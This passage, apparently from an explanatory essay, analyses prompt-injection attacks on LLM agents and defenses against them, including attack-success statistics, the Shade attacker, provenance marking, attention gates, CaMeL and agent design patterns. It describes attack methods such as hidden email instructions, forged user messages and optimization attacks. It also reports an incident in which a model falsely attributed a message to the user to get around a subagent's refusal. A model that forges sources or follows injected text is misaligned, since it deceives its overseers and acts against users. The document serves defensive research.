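If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%, but the reported figure for Opus 5 is 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even a true rate of 0.15%, the lowest that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The same calculation also overestimates the success rate of repeated attempts on other models. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a different Gray Swan benchmark, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

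| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The attempts are correlated, and the likeliest reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If scenario i has its own success rate pᵢ, the average chance of a success within k attempts over m scenarios is

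(1/m) · Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

This is lower than what the simpler formula gives for the average rate, unless all the scenarios have the same rate. Extra attempts add little in scenarios where the attacker has probably already succeeded or where attacks almost never work.

A simple case shows how uneven the scenarios might be. Suppose that Opus 5 is completely safe in most scenarios and equally vulnerable in all the others. To match the success rates of both 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, about 3.3% of scenarios must be vulnerable, and each attempt there must have about a 6.1% chance of success. The test had 28 scenarios, so 3.3% is roughly one of them. An attacker in that scenario would have a 61% chance of success within 15 attempts and a 96% chance within 50, but would never succeed in the other 27. The real scenarios surely don't divide this neatly, but an average of 0.2% is compatible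 with one scenario in which the agent is easy to hijack.

A persistent attacker should therefore change the situation or the technique instead of repeating similar attempts. As the vending machine attack shows, an attacker can also practice on a private copy and approach the real agent only with an attack that works. Another option is to send one email to many people. Anthropic gives the example of a message that reaches a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarizes it. If those agents run the same model with similar instructions, an attack that works on one will probably work on many, so correlation helps the attacker here.

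Anthropic argues that real attackers seldom know the exact setup they face and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair reason not to treat results from 200 attempts as forecasts of everyday risk. The argument is weaker for widely used products, where anyone can open an account and test attacks on their own mailbox.

### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

The best evidence about persistence comes from Shade, an attack system that Gray Swan improved while keeping the scenarios the same. Shade combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Gray Swan trained the original version on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer models, with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer, on a more varied set of attacks. Anthropic published both sets of results in September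 2026.

| Model | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Scenarios broken by stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without reasoning | 0.15% | 40.30% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with reasoning | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

Opus 5 resisted 97% of one attacker's attempts but only 9% of a stronger attacker's on the same tasks. Probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them reduced the stronger attacker's success rate to 18.21% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it trained on the scenarios it attacked, and treats the test as a stress test.

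Some successful attacks were against a different model from the one named in the table. Anthropic's newer models run behind classifiers that detect risky cybersecurity requests and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8. That model is easier to inject, so this safeguard increased the risk from prompt injection. In the test with the original Shade, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses for Fable 5.1 and 57% of those for Opus 5. None of Sonnet 5's requests went to another model in that test, which makes its increase from 0.3% to 19.47% easier to interpret.

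The result for Fable 5.1 is the most encouraging of the set. The stronger Shade's successes all came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, and those may have contained the most effective injections. And if Gray Swan again used older models to train the attacker, the test did not search for Fable 5.1's own weaknesses.

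Anthropic has since reduced how often this handover happens. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing of Claude Fable 5.2 in November showed about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than with Fable 5.1. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. Fewer blocks should expose this weaker model less often, but the figure comes from testing in Anthropic's products and doesn't measure attack success.

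### When more training attacks help less

A study from November 2026 suggests that the number of attacks developers have trained on, which they often cite as a sign of safety, can be misleading. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes how researchers in Canada, China and Sweden used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

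The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most effective attack hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

They think the attack tools had become repetitive. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to use that trick everywhere. The tools are supposed to vary their attacks, but they measure variety by wording, so RL-Hammer could meet the requirement by changing capital letters. The model then trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks.

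The finding doesn't mean that training made the model more vulnerable. Both copies had trained on attacks, and the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The difference of eight tasks could also be due to chance, and the two collections differed in more than size because they came from different tools.

PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, attacks on the standard AgentDojo tests succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and one hardened model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Attackers who revised their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

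### What the models have learned

Training could lower attack success rates in at least three ways. A model might learn to recognize known attacks, become better at judging where text comes from, or develop an Assistant character that is harder to corrupt. Each change would protect an agent in different situations, but system cards mostly don't distinguish between them.

Recognition of known attacks explains many of the results. GPT-5.6 Sol improved greatly against GPT-Red but hardly at all against Gray Swan's collection. Sonnet 5 resisted one version of Shade but often failed against the next. Ye and colleagues likewise suggested that models came to resist forged reasoning by learning to distrust reasoning that didn't sound like their own, a defense that a better imitation might get around. Recognition is still useful because attackers have to keep inventing new attacks, but it works least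 well against the most determined attackers.

There is less evidence that models have become better at telling where a request comes from. In the tests by Edelman and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 followed requests hidden in tool results about as often as the user's own, while 0.2% of Gray Swan's fixed attacks succeeded against the same model. The imitations in the two tests differed in quality, which may explain some of the gap. The requests also differed. Gray Swan's attacks aim at obviously harmful results, such as stealing or destroying data, so a model that refuses harmful actions whoever asks for them could do well there without distinguishing the user's requests from injected ones.

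Anthropic's more recent models show the same pattern. Fable 5.1 outperforms Opus 5 on the fixed attacks, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, accepts unverifiable claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5 does. An attacker could easily put such a claim in an email.

In an incident from Anthropic's internal monitoring, Fable 5.1 asked a subagent, a second copy that does part of the work, to post a code review. The subagent refused because the instruction came from another agent and not from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with a message falsely attributed to the user, and auto mode blocked the resulting command. The refusal shows progress in getting models to consider where an instruction comes from, but that progress is limited if another agent can forge the source. Anthropic found such workarounds in less than 0.01%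 of the model outputs it monitored.

Three of GPT-6 Astra's results fit a firmer Assistant, one that cares more about staying within its authority. OpenAI put agents in an environment with a simulated message board, where posts urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. Astra also resisted jailbreaks from attackers that OpenAI had not used in its training, and it was much less likely to work around restrictions in ordinary tasks. But OpenAI also expanded Astra's training against injections, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from character.

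In the inbox example, a firmer character would not help the user much if the assistant mistook the email for the user's request. To test whether training has made a model better at judging where text comes from, researchers could hide harmless requests in tool results, using styles of imitation the model did not see in training. They could then compare how the model responds to these requests with how it responds to the real user. PIPETTE's check on whether an action serves the user's task might help even when the model gets the source wrong, though a forged user message could also mislead the model about what the task is.

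### Rarer, but still possible

So far, training has made bad continuations rarer but not impossible, as predicted. Forged reasoning became much less effective but still worked some of the time. Published defenses that had kept attack success rates near zero failed against adaptive attackers, and so did Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 when Gray Swan improved its attacker. The prediction would be wrong if training stopped a type of attack and persistent attackers couldn't get it to work again. No public test has shown this for a model facing an attacker trained against that model.

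The improvement still matters. The success rate of fixed attacks fell by about two thirds in the few months between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and building an attacker as strong as the new Shade takes a lot of resources. Simulator theory doesn't predict how quickly training should increase the resources an attacker needs. The bound by Wolf and colleagues concerns the length of a single prompt, not the number of attempts an attack will take.

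The prediction is also not specific to simulator theory. A model that relies on superficial cues, or one with the exploitable quirks behind adversarial examples, would also resist familiar attacks and fail on new ones. On the strong reading, attackers can turn any Assistant into another character, but these tests record only whether the agent took a harmful action. A more informative test would train an attacker directly against Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, with no handover to a weaker model, and check whether the agent still behaves like the Assistant when an attack succeeds.

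## Marking provenance and limiting what untrusted text can do

A trained model still has to infer who wrote each piece of text, and a determined attacker can still mislead it. The software around the model doesn't have to infer that an email came from outside, because it fetched the email. Developers can pass this information to the model in a form that no sender can imitate. Or they can assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and restrict what it can do when that happens.

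### Putting the source into every word

Role tags mark only where a segment begins and ends, so the middle of a long email may be thousands of tokens from the nearest tag. Spotlighting, a technique from Microsoft, marks the email's text throughout. The software might insert an unusual character between the email's words, or encode the whole text, and the system prompt tells the model to treat anything in that form as data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) groups spotlighting with defenses that generally rely on learned behavior and offer no hard guarantee.

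Spotlighting is easy to add because it needs no retraining. When *The Same Zero* (2026) reran AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent with spotlighting completed about as many of them as an undefended one. But prompt-level defenses like this give limited protection. *Kairos* (2026) found that they lowered attack success by at most 10.2 percentage points. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested spotlighting and other defenses against adaptive attackers, and most of the defenses failed.

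Other researchers have moved the mark inside the network. A model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. The word "send" normally gets the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email. Segment embeddings add a second, learned list of numbers that represents the source. *ASIDE* instead rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), which preserves the information about the word. An attacker can't type a rotated word, because the software determines which tokens to rotate.

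The researchers trained six base models with this change on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks. They compared them with versions that had only special boundary tokens and a written explanation of which part was data. On average, the rotation lowered the success rate of injections from 14.7% to 4.9% in one set of text tasks, and from 15.3% to 8.8% in coding tasks. On two other sets, it lowered the rate from about 45% to 28% and 36%. Segment embeddings barely helped. When the researchers gave the injected words unrotated embeddings, the model obeyed them almost twice as often, so the rotation itself caused much of the resistance.

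However, a clear label wasn't enough to stop injections. In Llama 3.1 8B with rotated embeddings, a simple classifier could perfectly separate instructions and data from the first layer onward, but one set of injections still succeeded 47.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% without the rotation. The distinction was available in the model but often didn't affect its response, probably because no training example included an instruction in the data that the model should ignore.

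These attacks were also static and lasted a single turn. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted ASIDE to gpt-oss-20b in *Heads of Security*, and the model largely lost its ability to call tools. It completed only 10% of AgentDojo's tasks and almost none on three other agent benchmarks.

### Controlling how much a stranger's words count

Shilov and colleagues' own method works on attention heads, the components that set how much each earlier token influences the next one. A head gives each token j a score sⱼ, and the token's share of the head's attention is normally proportional to exp(sⱼ). They multiply this by a gate gⱼ between 0 and 1, so the share becomes

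gⱼ · exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ gᵢ · exp(sᵢ).

The gate's value depends on whether the software has labeled the token as trusted. Suppose a head would otherwise split its attention equally between the user's request and an injected command. With gates of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request's share rises from half to 1/1.1, or about 91%. Each head learns its own gates, so a head that extracts facts can still read untrusted text such as an email. Training adjusted only 18,432 numbers in gpt-oss-20b.

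The researchers trained the gates on the same kind of preference examples as SecAlign, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the mechanism. They then used reinforcement learning to train small models to write injections against each version. The table shows the highest success rate any of these attackers reached.

| Model | No defense | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
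| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

The last column may be too favorable. On gpt-oss-20b, the attacker trained directly against the gates succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. The 10% came from an attacker trained against SecAlign.

An attacker with full access to the model's parameters did much better. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol refine an optimization attack against the gates over 50 rounds, then used the attack to search for a 120-token string for each task. It reached a 50% success rate despite the gates, though it needed about three times as much compute as attacking the undefended model.

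The gates also have side effects. The gated version of gpt-oss-20b pointed out injections in emails 3% of the time, compared with 11% for the original, so users would get fewer warnings. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, Llama 3.3 70B completed 18.3% of tasks with the gates and 33.7% without them.

In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) combine several of these ideas. Their software labels each token as coming from the developer, the model, the user or an outside source. The network adds a learned embedding for the label and adjusts attention between each pair of sources. They report attack success rates near zero, and resistance to attacks optimized with full access to the model. It would be useful to know whether their design also resists the attack that reached a 50% success rate against the gates.

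### What a provenance signal says about the theory

Much of the vulnerability came from how little a text's true source affected the model's predictions. The gated models still predict each token from their whole context, including the hostile email, yet the success rate of the best attacks that didn't use the model's parameters fell from 97% to 10% on one model and from 99% to 1% on the other. This is evidence that reading a stranger's text in the same context isn't enough to explain the vulnerability.

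This is compatible with the substantive reading of simulator theory. In the earlier worked example, hostile sentences had almost no effect when the model ruled out the user as their author, and the gates may work similarly. In role-probe measurements on gpt-oss-20b, the gates made tool results register more reliably as tool text and lowered the userness of injections. But the gates also reduce how much the model attends to the email, regardless of the author it infers, so better identification of the speaker may explain only part of the gain.

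The ASIDE result for Llama 3.1 8B shows that identifying the speaker more accurately is not always enough, because the model represented the source correctly but often obeyed the text anyway. A provenance signal is most useful when training also teaches the model what the signal implies.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as code. Processors can now mark regions of memory as data that must never run, which helped, but no single measure ended the attacks. According to the paper, defending against prompt injection will probably take several layers too.

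### The inbox example under CaMeL

The second kind of defense assumes that the email will fool whatever model reads it. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Google DeepMind built on this in 2025 with CaMeL, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

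When the user asks for a summary of the morning's unread mail, the privileged model receives only that request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, roughly like this:

```
mail = get_unread_emails()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarize these emails", mail)
show_user(summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The first line fetches the three emails and stores them under the name "mail", without showing them to the privileged model. The interpreter tags the stored value with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes.

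The second line gives the emails to the quarantined model, which reads the hidden paragraph about the contract. That paragraph may completely control what the model writes, but the model can only return text. The interpreter stores the text as "summary" and tags it as untrusted because it derives from the emails. The third line shows it to the user. No line searches the user's files or sends anything, and nothing in the emails can add a line that does.

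Fixing the program in advance protects the choice of actions, which security researchers call control flow, but not the values that the actions use. Suppose the user instead asks the agent to send the latest contract to whoever requested it in today's mail. The program needs a line that sends the contract, and the quarantined model has to find the address. The hostile email could make that model return the attacker's address. DeepMind's researchers identified this flaw in Willison's original design.

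CaMeL therefore checks a policy before each tool call. A policy might let the agent send messages only to trusted recipients. The interpreter has recorded that this address came from an email, so it blocks the call or asks the user to approve it. The check works the same way however persuasive the email is. But the protection depends on someone writing the right policy and on the user reading the approval request. CaMeL's developers acknowledge both burdens, and Willison worries that people who see too many requests will approve them all.

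### How secure it is, and how much work it gets done

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Later tests confirm the security, but CaMeL often completes far fewer tasks in them. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran 97 tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed 49. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on.

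These figures come from researchers presenting a rival system or an extension, who may have spent less effort on getting CaMeL to work well. Nikolaou and colleagues recorded 48 tasks that CaMeL didn't complete. In 22 of them, the program didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger planning model might fix. Most of the others failed because a policy blocked them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies, so it protected only the choice of actions. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under a coordinating agent and tried five models. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

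On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to add the exact format of each tool's results to the tool's description, because CaMeL's planner has to write code for results it will never see, whereas a normal agent can look at a result before deciding how to use it.

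The remaining 0.2% of attacks exploited how one agent passes work to another. In a demonstration, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained an injection, and the coordinating agent pasted the resulting summary into its instructions to a third agent. The third agent's planner treated those instructions as its user's request and added a line that emailed the data to an outsider. Every agent was running CaMeL correctly, but the software had relabeled a stranger's text as the user's, so the attack could work without any model misjudging the text's style.

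Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents one channel for instructions and another for values from tools, and by making the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack in their benchmark then succeeded, and the performance of the two strongest models dropped by less than a further percentage point.

Mistakes in policies can also leave gaps unrelated to the model. *The Same Zero* describes a checker that looked for a message's destination in fields with names like "recipient" and "to". AgentDojo's email tool uses "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", which the checker missed. An error like this is much easier to fix than a model's tendency to follow untrusted instructions, but an attacker can exploit it every time until someone notices it.

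### Patterns for narrower agents

CaMeL is one of several ways to restrict an agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, on the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it, and they describe six patterns for doing this.

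| Pattern | Restriction | What a hostile email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change the contents or recipient of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about itself |
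| Dual model | The model with tools handles untrusted text only by name | Change the value behind the name |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change values, unless a policy blocks their use |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt once it has produced a query | This pattern targets attacks in the prompt, not in emails |

Tighter restrictions can make an agent far less useful. AgentDojo includes a simple defense in which the model names the tools it needs and the software disables the others. In *The Same Zero*, no attack succeeded against this defense, but the share of banking tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. The undefended agent had followed only 4.3% of the attacks, so the gain in security was small compared with the loss in usefulness.

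To tell which agents need such measures, designers can check for what Willison in June 2025 named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three, such as the email assistant in the inbox example, can leak data to whoever wrote the content. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. One of Microsoft's reported fixes after EchoLeak removes the exposure to untrusted content by keeping outside mail away from Copilot.

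The trifecta concerns data theft, but an injection can do harm without stealing anything. In the scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a marketing email gets an agent to mark a deadline message as read. No data leaves the mailbox, but the user may miss the deadline.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which Willison (2025) covers in his series *Prompt injection*, is broader. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate externally. Marking a message as read counts as changing something. An email assistant could follow the rule by summarizing mail in a read-only session and sending messages in a separate session that contains no untrusted mail. But two properties can still be dangerous together, since a shopping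 agent with no private data could place a bad order because of text on a product page.

Several systems from 2026 check an agent's actions as it works, without requiring a complete plan, to try to preserve more of its usefulness. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests this kind of enforcement by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the injection had already succeeded. The enforcement reduced the agent's usefulness by 8.6 percentage points. *Kairos* holds back some of an agent's actions at the boundary between the agent and other systems. An agent using Qwen3.6-35B completed 84.6% of ordinary tasks with Kairos and 87.0% without it. But on open-ended tasks under attack, Kairos lowered the completion rate from 55.5% to 37.1%.

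### When the task needs a stranger's words

All of these restrictions work best when the agent only has to process the untrusted text, but in many tasks that text has to influence what the agent does. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following its online setup guide, the agent has to follow instructions from a web page. A malicious step in the guide comes from the same source as the legitimate ones, so even a perfect provenance signal would not distinguish them. Shilov and colleagues accept that their strict separation doesn't suit such tasks.

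*AgentDyn* (2026) found that defenses reduced task completion more on its open-ended tasks than on AgentDojo. Under attack and without a defense, GPT-4o completed about half the tasks on both benchmarks. Most defended versions still completed more than half on AgentDojo, but all defended versions did much worse than the undefended model on AgentDyn. *The LLMbda Calculus* lets the developer explicitly approve particular untrusted values, which roughly doubled the share of tasks completed compared with CaMeL. This is somewhat less secure, because an attacker may control an approved value.

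An agent that recommends products faces a different problem, because it has to let reviews affect its recommendation and a seller can post fake ones. The fake reviews don't need to contain an order, pretend to be the user or change the agent's character. Even if the agent has accurate information about who posted each review, it can still recommend a bad product because it relies on false claims. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the map-reduce pattern for product recommendations, with a separate model for each review. This can keep one review from changing how the agent reads the others, but a hundred fake reviews would still shift the result.

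The inbox example has this weakness even under CaMeL. The program gives all three emails to the quarantined model at once, so the hostile email could make the model leave out the meeting that moved to Thursday. The interpreter would still show the summary to the user, because it was derived from emails as expected. Summarizing each email separately would protect the other two, because the hostile email could then distort only its own summary. But that summary might still contain a convincing lie, such as a false deadline for sending the contract. CaMeL tracks where a claim came from but doesn't check whether it is true, so the lie could reach the user, who might act on it.

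For many jobs, the restrictions make an agent only slightly less useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should rarely depend on the emails' contents, so a flexible enough plan would handle most requests. When a restricted agent fails, the user usually notices and can do the task by hand, but nobody can take back a contract once an agent has sent it to a stranger.

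Whether the protection is worth its cost depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose CaMeL causes 13 additional failures per 100 tasks, about the average loss for the two strongest models in the professional tasks, and each failure costs the user $2 of time. That comes to 26 cents per task. If a leaked contract costs $10,000, CaMeL pays for itself when it prevents more than about one leak per 38,000 tasks. Leaks might be rarer than that for an agent that reads ordinary web pages, since Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on roughly one page in 124,000 and most of those were harmless. They could easily be more frequent for an agent that reads a finance department's mailbox, because anyone can write to it and criminals have already begun sending such mailboxes invoices with hidden instructions.
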